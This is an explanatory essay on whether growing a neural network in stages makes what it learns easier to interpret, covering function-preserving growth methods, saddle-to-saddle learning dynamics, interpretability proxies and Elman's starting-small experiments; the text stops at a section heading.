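# Does growing a neural network in stages make what it learns easier to interpret?

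## What is staged growth, and how could one tell that it made a network more interpretable?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear rule, the activation function. Units are arranged in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Training begins from mostly random weights. For each batch of examples, gradient descent calculates how the loss (a number that measures how wrong the outputs are) would change with every weight, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Many thousands of such steps can produce a network that classifies images or continues a text very well, but training doesn't show how the network does this. Interpretability research tries to work that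 out from the weights and the internal activity.

Designers normally fix a network's number of units and layers in advance and train all the layers together from the first step, which is called end-to-end training. In staged growth, training starts with a smaller network, which gains capacity in one or more steps as training continues. Capacity means whatever a network can use to represent functions: units, layers, connections, resolution or bandwidth. If the order in which capacity is added affects the solution that training reaches, a grown network could differ internally from a network of the same final size trained all at once, and might be easier for a person to understand. Testing this requires defining what a growth step does to a network and what "easier to understand" means.

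### Three choices in a growth step

Anyone who enlarges a partly trained network has to decide what to add, how to initialise the new weights, and whether to keep training the old ones. *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (2026) divides the problem slightly differently, into when to add neurons, where to add them and how to initialise them. Its method adds neurons to every layer and a new layer at the end of every block.

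New units need careful initialisation. If their weights are random, they send meaningless signals into units that have already learned something, a risk that *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* describes as feeding them "garbage". Setting the new units' outgoing weights to zero avoids this, because the new units then have no initial effect on the rest of the network. However, according to *Shared-Weights Extender and Gradient Voting for Neural Network Expansion* (2025), newly inserted neurons often become inactive across the whole dataset within a few passes through it, and then contribute nothing. It proposes a short phase in which new neurons use the parameters of existing ones. The remaining option is to copy units that already work.

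Some methods freeze the old weights, holding them fixed while later parts train. The classic example is cascade-correlation, a 1990 method that adds hidden units and stops training the existing ones. One reason for freezing was that new, randomly initialized units produce misleading gradients, which can damage what the old units have learned. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) argued in *Net2Net* that it is safe to train every weight from the start if the growth step is function-preserving, meaning that the larger network initially computes the same outputs as the smaller one for every input.

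### Copying a neuron, and adding a silent layer

Suppose a unit has an activation of 1.5 on some input and an outgoing weight of 0.8, so it contributes 1.2 to a unit in the next layer. If we replace it with two units that have the same incoming weights and give each an outgoing weight of 0.4, each copy has an activation of 1.5 and contributes 0.6, so the total is still 1.2. The same holds for any input, because the copies always have the same activation as the original. In their general recipe, Chen and colleagues divide a unit's outgoing weights by *k* when it ends up with *k* copies.

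The problem is that further training doesn't make the two copies differ. The gradient on a copy's outgoing weight *v* is *g·h*, where *g* is the rate at which the loss changes with the input to the receiving unit and *h* is the copy's activation. This gradient is equal for both copies. The gradient on an incoming weight that carries the input *x* is *g·v·φ′·x*, where *φ′* is the slope of the activation function. It is also equal for both copies, because *v* is 0.4 in each case. Since the copies start out identical and receive the same updates, they stay identical, and the wider network can't use its extra weights to compute anything new.

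The copies must differ in some way before they can learn different things. Chen and colleagues added a little noise to the copies, which preserved the function only approximately, or relied on training methods that are already random, such as dropout, which switches off units at random. *LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) keeps the step exact by splitting the outgoing weight unequally. Weights of 0.5 and 0.3 still sum to 0.8, as 0.4 and 0.4 do, but the gradients on the incoming weights are now in the ratio 5 to 3, so the copies drift apart.

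In *SPARKLING*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in practice for language models. They trained a model with about 0.5 billion active parameters on 200 billion tokens (word fragments) and doubled the width of some of its layers at the halfway point. Plain copying kept the outputs intact, but the copied models recovered more slowly and ended with a higher loss than models whose new weights were random or partly zero. The lock held under two quite different optimisers, AdamW and Muon. When they cleared the optimiser's running averages for only the new copies and briefly raised those copies' learning rate, copying became the best of the options they compared.

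Adding depth without changing what the network computes is simpler. In many modern networks, a layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it, so it takes in *x* and passes on *x + f(x)*. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, this running vector is called the residual stream. If a new layer of this kind is inserted with its last weight matrix set to zero, *f(x)* is zero, the layer passes on *x* unchanged, and the deeper network computes what the shallower one did. The new layer can still learn. Its internal activations are not zero, so the last matrix receives a gradient and moves away from zero at the first step, and the layer's earlier weights then begin to learn too. Wang and colleagues used this construction along with a variant in which duplicated neurons with opposite outgoing weights cancel each other. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing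 Overparameterized Networks* (2026) treats duplication and this kind of cancellation as two general ways to add neurons without changing the network's function.

For layers without the running sum, Chen and colleagues inserted a layer that multiplies by the identity matrix. This works with the common ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero and so changes nothing when applied a second time. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) notes that it fails with sigmoid and tanh. Growth can also succeed without preserving the network's function. In *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), duplicating a language model's layers changes its function but still gives a strong baseline.

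### Why people grow networks

Researchers grow networks in stages mostly to save computation. By a common approximation, training a language model takes six operations per active parameter per token, so each token takes less computation while the model is smaller. In the largest experiment of Yu and colleagues, the model grew from 450 million to 1.5 billion active parameters halfway through training. This took 11.7 × 10²⁰ operations, 35% fewer than the 18 × 10²⁰ used to train the large model from scratch. Wang and colleagues reported savings of 56.7% for vision transformers and 33.2% for the language model BERT. The original *Net2Net* experiments had the same purpose. A widened image classifier reached its final accuracy after roughly 3 million batches, while a randomly initialised one took about 2 million more. Yuan, Savarese and Maire (2023), in *Accelerated Training via Incrementally Growing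 Neural Networks*, also aimed for accuracy comparable to or better than that of fixed-size training, with less computation.

Growth has also been used for other purposes. Mounir, Douka and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Architecture Growth*, used it to let the data determine the width of networks that decode brain recordings. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026) is partly about how to maintain accuracy over a long series of changing tasks. Interpretability is seldom the aim, which limits what the evidence shows about it. An engineer would welcome a grown network that is as accurate as one trained from scratch, but equal accuracy doesn't show whether the two reach their answers in the same way.

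Yu and colleagues suggest that grown models settle in a different region of the space of solutions from models trained from scratch. They offer this to explain why their largest grown model had a slightly higher final loss than its from-scratch counterpart (2.2415 against 2.2225) but a better average on downstream tests (62.55 against 60.89). This is a conjecture based on test scores, which are weak evidence about a network's internal structure.

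### Properties that stand in for interpretability

Understanding is hard to measure, so researchers measure properties they expect to accompany it. Six of these properties recur in work on growing networks, and each can improve without making the network easier for a person to understand.

*Modularity* has two senses. In the account of Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, a network is structurally modular if it contains groups of units with denser connections inside the group than to the outside, and functionally modular if its components work with some independence and specialise in what they do. The usual structural score compares the wiring with chance:

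Q = (1/2m) · Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m)

The sum runs over pairs of units in the same module; Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of all connections of unit i, and m is the total over the network. A high Q says that the wiring is clumped. It does not say what any clump computes, and a clump of a thousand units can be as opaque as the whole. The search for clumps can also go wrong: the standard algorithm cut across coherent modules in the networks of Soligo and colleagues. For this reason they went on to alter weights inside the modules and observe how the behaviour of their agents, which moved around small grids, changed. (A penalty on long connections had produced these modules, not growth.)

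*Sparsity* means that few weights differ from zero, or that few units are active on a given input. Having fewer connections to trace does not always make a network easier to interpret. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, by removing more and more weights and counting the units that responded to concepts a person can identify. The count stayed level until so many weights had been removed that accuracy began to fall.

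*Low polysemanticity* means that few neurons respond to several unrelated features. A polysemantic neuron might react to both cat faces and car bonnets, so an observer cannot tell from its activity alone which is present. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share directions in the space of activations. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that some directions, which combine several neurons, are more interpretable than individual neurons. Scores for single neurons can therefore mislead, because a network whose features line up with its neurons will score better than one that represents the same features as combinations of neurons.

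A neuron that never activates is never polysemantic, and it also makes the network's activity look sparser. If newly inserted neurons tend to be inactive, a grown network can improve on both measures just by having more of them, so both measures should exclude inactive neurons. Such neurons can be very common. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* examined one network in which more than nine tenths of the units in two of the three hidden layers were inactive.

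A feature is *localised* if a small, identifiable part of the network carries it. An investigator then knows where to look, but still has to work out the mechanism. An internal representation has *disentangled factors* if each coordinate varies with only one source of variation in the data, such as an object's position or size. Researchers normally need to know the true factors beforehand to score this, and a layer's representation may be disentangled even if nobody can follow the computation that produces it. A network has *regular layer structure* if its layers form a recognisable pattern, such as blocks that do similar work in a repeated order. A growth step that copies layers creates some of that similarity by construction, and repeating a block does not make it easier to understand.

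### What a direct test would look like

A better test is whether a person can isolate the part of the network responsible for a behaviour, and can then predict something from it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) provide a model for this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, although they studied sparsity. They trained small transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero, and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of units and channels with the connections between them, that could still reach a fixed loss. They ablated everything outside the circuit by freezing it at its average activation. At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense ones. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged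 performance, as it should if the circuit is responsible for the behaviour.

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy", and they read three circuits by hand, spending about a researcher-day on each. One circuit tracked how deeply a list was nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. An average gets diluted as the text gets longer, so the explanation implied that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. This confirmed prediction is stronger evidence than any score, because it could have shown the explanation to be wrong.

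Some tests measure more directly how well people understand a network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used a large psychophysical study to measure how well people could make sense of individual units in image models. Neither larger models and datasets nor the other design choices compared made the units easier to interpret. Plausible expectations about which networks are easier to interpret can therefore fail when tested on people.

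Passing an ablation test does not establish that a circuit uses the same mechanism as the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) defines a circuit as faithful if ablating all connections outside it leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged, but different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Olah (2025) makes this point in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, using the example of sorting algorithms. He is concerned with simplified components that researchers substitute for the real ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true workings are known, where the substitute turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps and still matched the outputs. A replication of the main results of Gao and colleagues, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents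 evidence that the pruned sparse circuits do not reflect what the full model computes.

A claim that growth made a network more interpretable should rest on more than one kind of evidence. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses two complementary checks on each explanation of a single weight, and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. A similar test of growth would prune a grown network and a from-scratch network to the same performance on the same tasks, compare their circuits, and then test which circuits better help people predict behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find them. The sparse models are not evidence for growth, because Gao and colleagues started with every connection available and removed connections during training, which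 reduced capacity rather than adding it.

### A fair comparison, and four confounds

A schedule effect is a difference between networks caused by when capacity was added. To detect one, an experimenter has to compare a grown network with one trained at full size from the start, giving both the same final architecture, data and training budget. The experimenter also has to repeat both runs with several random seeds, because networks trained the same way differ from seed to seed.

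"The same budget" can mean equal numbers of tokens or equal computation. With equal tokens, the grown models of Yu and colleagues used less computation and ended with a slightly higher loss than the from-scratch models, but with equal computation they ended with a lower loss. The choice matters for interpretability because a less capable network may have less inside it to explain. Comparing the circuits of networks with equal loss, as Gao and colleagues did for sparse and dense models, removes that ambiguity.

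Random seeds matter at least as much. Mounir and colleagues ran 34,596 training fits on twelve datasets, with the same number of epochs, the same optimiser and three seeds throughout. The largest advantage they found for growth was 2.9 percentage points, less than the typical spread of 4.4 points between seeds of a single configuration. The advantage appeared only when they averaged over recordings from 324 people. If a claim about modules or polysemantic neurons rests on one grown network and one ordinary network, the difference between them could come from the seeds alone.

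Radhakrishnan, Lindner and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Neural Networks*, come closer to isolating the effect of timing, though only for loss and accuracy and on very small problems. They compared growing and static networks of equal final size over 100 to 200 trials. On a curve-fitting task with five hidden neurons, the static networks' average final loss was about five times that of the growing ones. The gap disappeared when the networks grew so fast that they reached full size early, and it reversed when they grew so slowly that they were still small at the end. Timing was not quite the only difference, because the growing networks trained with an extra loss term that pushed their size towards a target.

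Four other changes often accompany growth and can produce a difference on their own. One is freezing, which prevents old units from adapting to new ones and may itself cause a clean boundary between them. To separate this effect from that of growth, an experiment can grow the network without freezing, or freeze the same parts at the same points in training in a network that had its full size from the start.

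Initialising new units or layers as copies of existing ones can leave groups that are nearly identical, which may appear as modules or a regular pattern in a similarity measure. An experimenter can repeat the growth with new units or layers that are initialised randomly or to output zero, and check whether the structure still appears.

When the growth rule decides when to stop, it is easy to overlook that the final architecture may differ from the reference model's. The network that gained 2.9 points in the study by Mounir and colleagues had a median width of 26 filters, against 40 in the reference model. Training a network from scratch at width 26 would show how much of the gain came from the width. In the same study, a deeper network did worse than its reference by 3.6 to 7.3 points. However, the software could not grow the original design, so the researchers used a substitute with two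 stages instead of four. They rightly do not attribute the deficit to growth alone.

The last confound is a task curriculum, in which the training data become harder or more detailed as the network grows. To control for this, a full-size network should go through the same curriculum. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* makes this kind of comparison over a run of 800 tasks that keep rewiring the input. The growing network held its accuracy, while ordinary networks of the same size and of the growing network's starting width both declined.

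## Why might the order in which capacity arrives change what is learned?

The order might not change what is learned, because a network that has all its units from the start still tends to learn simple things before complicated ones. Staged growth may only impose an order that training follows anyway. The case for this is clearest in networks simple enough to solve exactly.

### Full-size networks also learn in stages

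*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies linear networks, which have no activation function. With one hidden layer, such a network multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training two is more complicated because the gradient on each depends on the other.

The relationship between inputs and outputs in the data can be split into modes. Each mode pairs one pattern across the inputs with one pattern across the outputs, and its strength *s* measures how closely the two go together. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition (SVD), finds the patterns and their strengths. When the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights line up with the modes, each mode develops independently of the others. Let *p* be the weight from a mode's input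 pattern to the hidden layer, and *q* the weight from there to its output pattern. The network then reproduces the mode with strength *u = pq*, and gradient descent in very small steps gives

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where τ is the training time constant. If *p* and *q* start equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While *u* is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to *s*, then levels off as it approaches *s*. A mode that starts at u₀ is half learned at time (1/(2s)) · ln(s/u₀ − 1), in units of τ.

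If two modes with strengths 4 and 1 both start from u₀ = 0.01, the strong mode is half learned at time 0.75 or so and the weak one at about 2.30. When the strong mode is 99% complete, at about 1.32, the weak one has reached only 12% of its final strength. Smaller initial weights separate the stages further. With u₀ = 10⁻⁶, the weak mode is at about 0.01% when the strong one is 99% complete. The loss then falls sharply, stays flat for a while, and falls sharply again, even though the network gains no units.

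Simulated linear networks that started from small random weights closely followed these curves. A nonlinear network trained on 32 patterns whose features came from a branching tree also did, though Saxe and colleagues caution that this match probably depends on the problem.

In this setting, adding hidden units in stages does not change the function the network finally learns. Gradient descent has no poor local minima to get stuck in, and a network with *N* hidden units ends up with the *N* strongest modes. Suppose we train a linear network with one hidden unit until it has learned the strength-4 mode, and then add a second unit so that it can learn the strength-1 mode. A network that starts with two hidden units learns the same modes in the same order and ends with the same function. The training history can affect only how each mode's strength is divided between the weights *p* and *q*.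 Very small gradient steps leave *p² − q²* unchanged, so a mode that starts with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0 keeps a difference of 0.25 throughout. Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks all weights, would remove this difference.

### A wide network that behaves like a narrow one

The flat stretches in the loss occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Training slows near one saddle, then eventually moves away towards the next, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) reports that in two-layer linear networks, the predictions during each flat stretch match a version of the target that keeps only its strongest modes. The length of a flat stretch grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the initial weight size, while the move to the next saddle takes roughly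 constant time.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account to convolutional networks, networks with ReLU activations and simplified attention layers. Adding a unit whose weights are all zero to a narrow network that has finished training gives a wider network that computes the same function and also has zero gradient. Under mild conditions this point is a saddle, because the extra unit makes it possible to lower the loss. The paper also shows that certain relationships between weights persist during training. For example, a unit whose weights are all zero stays that way, and two ReLU units with proportional weights keep them proportional. While such relationships hold, the wide network can compute only what a narrower one could.

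A network trained from small weights can stay close to these arrangements during a plateau and leave them one at a time. Its effective width then increases while its actual width stays fixed. A ReLU network gains bends in its output, a convolutional network gains filters, and an attention layer gains heads, the parallel units that determine which parts of the input are combined. On this account, every full-size network grows internally during training if its initial weights are small enough.

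Kumar and Haupt (2025) turned the idea into a growth algorithm in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*. They study networks whose output scales by a fixed power when all the weights scale together. When the weights start very small, they first turn towards directions in which the network's output correlates with the targets, and only later become large. Many neurons still have near-zero weights at this stage and become active at later saddles. Neuron Pursuit starts with one neuron per layer, trains the network, adds a neuron with calculated weights, and trains the enlarged network. If this is a good model of ordinary training, growing the network this way should produce much the same solution as training it at full size from the start.

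Zhang and colleagues found that copying a neuron exactly produces a point with zero gradient, but that the saddles training visits are of other kinds. A network grown by function-preserving duplication may therefore start its next phase from a point that full-size training would not have passed through.

### How far the stages extend to real networks

The theory only partly covers realistic networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses how training leaves its first saddle. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^¼ times any other. At layer 16 this guarantees only a factor of 2, so the layer need not act like a single unit. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* proves that two-layer networks learn the relevant inputs one after another, for a particular class of functions and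 under technical assumptions about training. Kumar and Haupt consider it unproved that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) considers the picture most applicable to early learning and simple settings, because noise and high-dimensional effects complicate the sequence of saddles in larger networks. Initialisation also matters, because a network with large initial weights can fit its data while those weights barely move, and its loss then falls smoothly. Growing such a network would introduce stages that ordinary training lacks, which is one reason to expect the schedule to have an effect.

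Still, there is good evidence that ordinary networks learn simple statistics first. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying networks during training, reviews experiments in which image classifiers learn differences between class averages, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more complex statistics. Early in training, language models form a subnetwork that predicts the next token from the current one alone. *Position* also notes that networks may instead prefer patterns that occur unusually often in the training data, which happen to be simple.

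Developmental interpretability tries to use this order to understand the finished network. Its proponents, who proposed it in 2023, compare it to embryology, which explains an organism's form by tracing its development. They look for phase transitions, which are sudden changes in a network's behaviour or structure during training. One example is the formation of induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue a sequence it has already seen. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which relates learning to the geometry of low-loss regions in the space of possible weights. The theory describes a probability distribution over many networks, whereas a training run follows a single one. The proponents conjecture that transitions in this distribution are linked to those seen in training, and they don't claim that everything a network learns arises in a transition.

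A sudden fall in the loss may not correspond to a sudden change in any component. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which many attention heads became induction-like gradually, and the sharp change appeared only in their combined effect. It adds that the link between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and head specialisation is not fully established in realistic transformers. With staged growth, the experimenter would know exactly when each unit arrived, but the function it eventually performs could still develop slowly or spread into older units.

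### How adding units one at a time can mislead

The modes of a linear network are uncorrelated, so learning the strongest first does no harm. It can do harm when the available units overlap. In an invented example, a network builds its output from a fixed set of four candidate units, each represented by the vector of its activations over the training examples. The vectors *a*, *b* and *c* are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they do not overlap. The target is *y = a + b*, so *a* and *b* are its true components. The fourth candidate is a mixture, *d = 0.7a + 0.7b + 0.14c*, whose length is also almost exactly 1.

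A greedy method adds whichever unit currently correlates best with what remains to be explained. Here correlation means the dot product of two vectors:

| Candidate | Correlation with the target | Correlation with the remainder after adding *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0.02 |
| *b* | 1 | 0.02 |
| *c* | 0 | −0.20 |
| *d* | 1.4 | 0 |

The method takes *d* first, because *d* contains a good deal of both components. Most of what then remains is the unwanted trace of *c* that came with *d*, so the method takes *c* second. If we refit both output weights, the result is

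y = (1/0.7)·d − 0.2·c

which is exact. The network has two units and no error, but neither unit is one of the true components. If an investigator ablated *c*, the output would change, and they might conclude that the target depends on *c*. In fact *c* is there only to cancel an impurity in *d*.

A joint search over pairs of units could return either *a* and *b* or *d* and *c*, since both pairs fit exactly. A preference for small output weights doesn't determine which pair it returns, because the answer depends on how size is measured. The sum of the squared weights is slightly lower for *a* and *b* (2 against about 2.08), but the sum of their absolute values is lower for *d* and *c* (about 1.63 against 2).

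Greedy selection would take *a* and *b* if the mixture *d* were not a candidate. The result also depends on the candidates being fixed, because a unit with adjustable weights might learn *a + b* directly, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't search through pairs of candidates. The example therefore shows that growth can lead to a less readable solution, but not how often it does.

### Error rates without readable units

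There are well-known guarantees for greedy methods, but they concern accuracy. Lee Jones in 1992 and Andrew Barron in 1993 analysed what happens when the target function *f* is a weighted average of available units, each of size at most *B*. At every step, a greedy procedure shrinks its current sum a little and adds the unit that lowers the error most. After *n* units, the squared error is at most

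(B² − ‖f‖²)/n

where ‖f‖ is the size of the target. Doubling the number of units therefore halves the bound.

The reason is fairly simple. Call the constant in the numerator *C* and the current squared error *eₙ*. If the procedure gives the new unit a share λ and the old sum a share 1 − λ, some choice of unit achieves

eₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 − λ)²·eₙ + λ²·C

This is true because *f* is an average of the units. If we drew the new unit at random from that average, its deviation from *f* would on average neither add to the existing error nor cancel it. At least one unit must do as well as a random draw does on average. Setting λ to 1/(n + 1) turns a bound of C/n into one of C/(n + 1), and the same argument applies to each later unit. Barron also identified a broad class of functions for which networks of sigmoid units achieve this rate regardless of the number of inputs, although the constant can grow with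 that number.

The guarantee does not specify which units the procedure picks, so a fast error rate is no evidence that the units match the parts of the problem. In the invented example, suppose that units may have any length up to 2. The target is then the average of 2*a* and 2*b*, *C* is 4 − 2 = 2, and the squared error after two units can be at most 1. The pair *a* and *b* meets this bound, but so does the pair *d* and *c*, and so does *a* alone, with an error of exactly 1.

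The procedure also never revises the units it has already chosen. Liu, Wu and Wang (2019) object in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures* that such methods can't correct earlier mistakes, and that finding the best new neuron at each step is a hard optimisation problem. Their alternative keeps every weight trainable and creates each new neuron from an existing one.

### Growing from a network that has stalled

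Liu and colleagues wait until ordinary training stops improving the loss. They then consider replacing a neuron with two copies, each with half the original output weight, and moving the copies' incoming weights a small distance ε in opposite directions. To a first approximation, the two changes in output cancel. What remains depends on the splitting matrix,

S = E[Φ′(σ) · ∇²σ]

where σ is the neuron's output, ∇²σ describes how that output curves as the neuron's weights change, Φ′ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output, and E is an average over the data. If the smallest eigenvalue λ of *S* is negative, moving the copies apart along its eigenvector changes the loss by ε²λ/2, which is a decrease. If every eigenvalue is positive, no small split of that neuron can help.

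Splitting a neuron can lower the loss even where moving the original neuron can't. The curvature of the loss in a given direction is the sum of a part from *S* and a part that arises because moving the neuron shifts its output. Suppose these parts are −2 and 3. The total is 1, so moving the single neuron by 0.1 in either direction raises the loss by 0.005. Splitting it and moving the copies by 0.1 in opposite directions leaves only the first part, so the loss falls by 0.01. The extra neuron therefore turns the old network's minimum into a saddle point.

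For small splits, the effects of splitting different neurons add up, so the algorithm can score each neuron separately and split those with the most negative eigenvalues. It then trains all the weights again. According to *Steepest Descent Neural Architecture Optimization* (2020), this process can end too early, because the loss may still be fairly high when no further split helps. To fix this, the paper's method also allows copies with negative output weights.

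In an experiment that bears directly on interpretability, Liu and colleagues applied splitting to an image classifier with a layer of prototypes, which the design forces to resemble realistic images. They trained it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, starting from a single prototype. The blurriest prototypes tended to split first, and the prototypes they split into were clearer. This may be because a blurry prototype is a compromise between several shapes, which leaves a lot of error for a split to remove. However, the design already favoured readable prototypes, and having more of them could make each one clearer regardless of when they were added.

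Another of their experiments suggests that the final architecture can matter more than how it was reached. They grew image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, then discarded the learned weights and retrained the same architectures from random initialisations. The retrained networks were about as accurate as the grown ones, or better. Splitting had found good layer widths, but growing the networks in stages gave no advantage in accuracy.

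*GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2022) is mainly about how to initialise a new neuron, and it adds neurons at times and places fixed in advance. In the main version, the new neuron's incoming weights are zero, so it outputs zero at first. Its outgoing weights determine the size of the gradient that the incoming weights receive. GradMax computes a matrix of correlations between the activity in the layer below and the loss gradient in the layer above, then uses SVD to find the outgoing weights, for a given overall size, that make the new gradient as large as possible. If the matrix had singular values of 3 and 1, choosing the first direction would give a gradient three times as large as choosing the second.

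Ordinary training of a full-size network has a similar effect. In the linear case that Zhang and colleagues analyse, small weights near a saddle grow fastest along the top singular vectors of the correlation between the inputs and the remaining error. For a linear network with squared loss, GradMax computes the same directions. It therefore immediately selects the directions that ordinary training would have amplified from small random weights, which is a reason to expect the two methods to reach similar solutions.

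The grown networks were usually somewhat less accurate than full-size ones. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, a network grown with GradMax reached 68.6%, compared with 66.9% when the added neurons were initialised randomly and 70.8% for the full-size network. For one network on CIFAR-10, the gap between the grown and full-size versions was 1.8 points, and it fell to 0.4 with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. The grown networks trained for the same number of steps but used less computation, and the neurons added late had less time to learn. Their lower accuracy may therefore reflect unfinished training as much as a different kind of solution.

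### When further training erases the route

In the post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. They take no firm position on how strong it is, but list mechanisms that would strengthen or weaken it. For a network that keeps training all its weights after the last growth step, the question is whether it learns the same things it would have learned without growing in stages.

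The order in which capacity arrives should not affect what is finally learned if there is only one good solution, as for the function computed by a linear network. Its effect can also disappear when a later mechanism replaces an earlier one, as in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. Solutions that look quite different may also be connected by paths of low loss, so that training can drift from one to another. Each of these processes takes time and requires weights that are free to change, as well as something to change them, such as remaining error, noise or a penalty on large weights.

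Features learned early can remove that push. In the invented example, the correlation between *a* and what remains to be explained falls from 1 to about 0.02 once *d* is in place, so a unit that could learn *a* receives a signal about fifty times weaker. Once *c* is added, the error and the gradient are both zero, so gradient descent on the loss alone would leave the network with *d* and *c* even if every weight were trainable. Hebbar and Hubinger also mention features that depend on several steps, none of which is useful alone. A growth rule that selects additions by their immediate benefit could miss every part of such a feature, whereas a full-size network at least has the units to develop the parts together.

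Replies to the post give evidence both for and against path dependence. One commenter notes that induction heads form at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes and architectures, which suggests that many different training paths produce the same structure. Another cites evidence of "ossification", in which earlier training leaves a network less able to adapt to new data. A third observes that strong path dependence is easier to demonstrate than its absence, because showing that two networks are equivalent would require comparing them on practically every input.

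Growing a network could change what it learns even if nearly all random starting points lead to the same solution. A deliberate change early in training can put the weights where a random start would almost never put them, and training from there might lead to a different solution. Growth is such a change, because many of the final network's weights don't exist during the early stages.

The answer may also depend on whether one compares the features a network learns or how it encodes them. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference presentation, compares grokking with steady learning on three tasks: modular addition, handwritten digits and a model of magnetism from physics. The networks learned the same features in both cases but encoded them differently. That difference might determine whether an investigator can find a feature in a single neuron or has to look for it across many.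 Two encodings that fit the data equally well have the same loss, so a readable arrangement produced by growth could survive further training just as easily as an unreadable one.

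## Does an early limit on capacity leave a lasting mark?

Further training may erase a network's early solution or build on it. To find out which, an experimenter can restrict a network early in training, lift the restriction, keep training, and compare the result with a network that was never restricted. If the two still differ, the restriction has left a lasting mark. That mark doesn't necessarily make the network easier to interpret, because it could just as well be a defect.

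Few experiments on early limits change the number of units in the network. Most limit the network's memory, its input, the size of its weights or the amount of data, so some are more relevant to staged growth than others.

### A network with a widening memory

In the best-known case, Elman (1993) asked in *Learning and development in neural networks* whether a child's limited memory might help the child learn a language. He used a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word, the network copies the activations of its 70 hidden units into a set of context units, which feed into the hidden layer together with the next word. This feedback is the network's only memory of the earlier part of the sentence.

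The network had to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar with singular and plural forms, several types of verb and nested relative clauses. In "boy who dogs chase sees girl", for example, "sees" must agree with "boy" even though "dogs" is closer. Elman first trained the network on the full language, and it failed even on its training sentences. It sometimes matched a subject to a distant verb but got a nearby pair wrong.

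He then tried two schedules of five phases each. One made the sentences harder with each phase. The other used the full language throughout but erased the context units every few words, waiting longer between erasures with each phase.

| Phase | Sentences with relative clauses (first schedule) | Memory window (second schedule) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3–4 words |
| 2 | 25% | 4–5 words |
| 3 | 50% | 5–6 words |
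| 4 | 75% | 6–7 words |
| 5 | 100% | unlimited |

Each phase lasted five epochs (passes through the sentences), except the first phase with limited memory, which lasted twelve. Elman reported that both schedules worked equally well. With the first schedule, the average cosine between the network's predictions and the observed word frequencies was 0.852, where 1 is a perfect match.

The second schedule counts as staged growth in a broad sense, because the network gained bandwidth but no units or weights. Elman's explanation was that a short window hides long-distance dependencies, so the network first learns to distinguish nouns from verbs and singular from plural, and later learning builds on these distinctions. He also thought that early learning was hard to undo. The gradient on a unit's incoming weights includes the slope of its activation function, which is *a*(1 − *a*) for a sigmoid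 unit with activation *a*. This slope is 0.25 at an activation of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so the same error changes the weights of a unit at 0.99 about 25 times less than those of a unit at 0.5.

Elman acknowledged that this rigidity could also do harm. His example was exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that is true when exactly one of them is true. If the case where both inputs are true is withheld until late in training, a network typically learns ordinary "or", which fits the other three cases, and then can't correct itself. An early restriction helps only if what the network learns under it remains useful for the full problem.

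### Why Rohde and Plaut found the opposite

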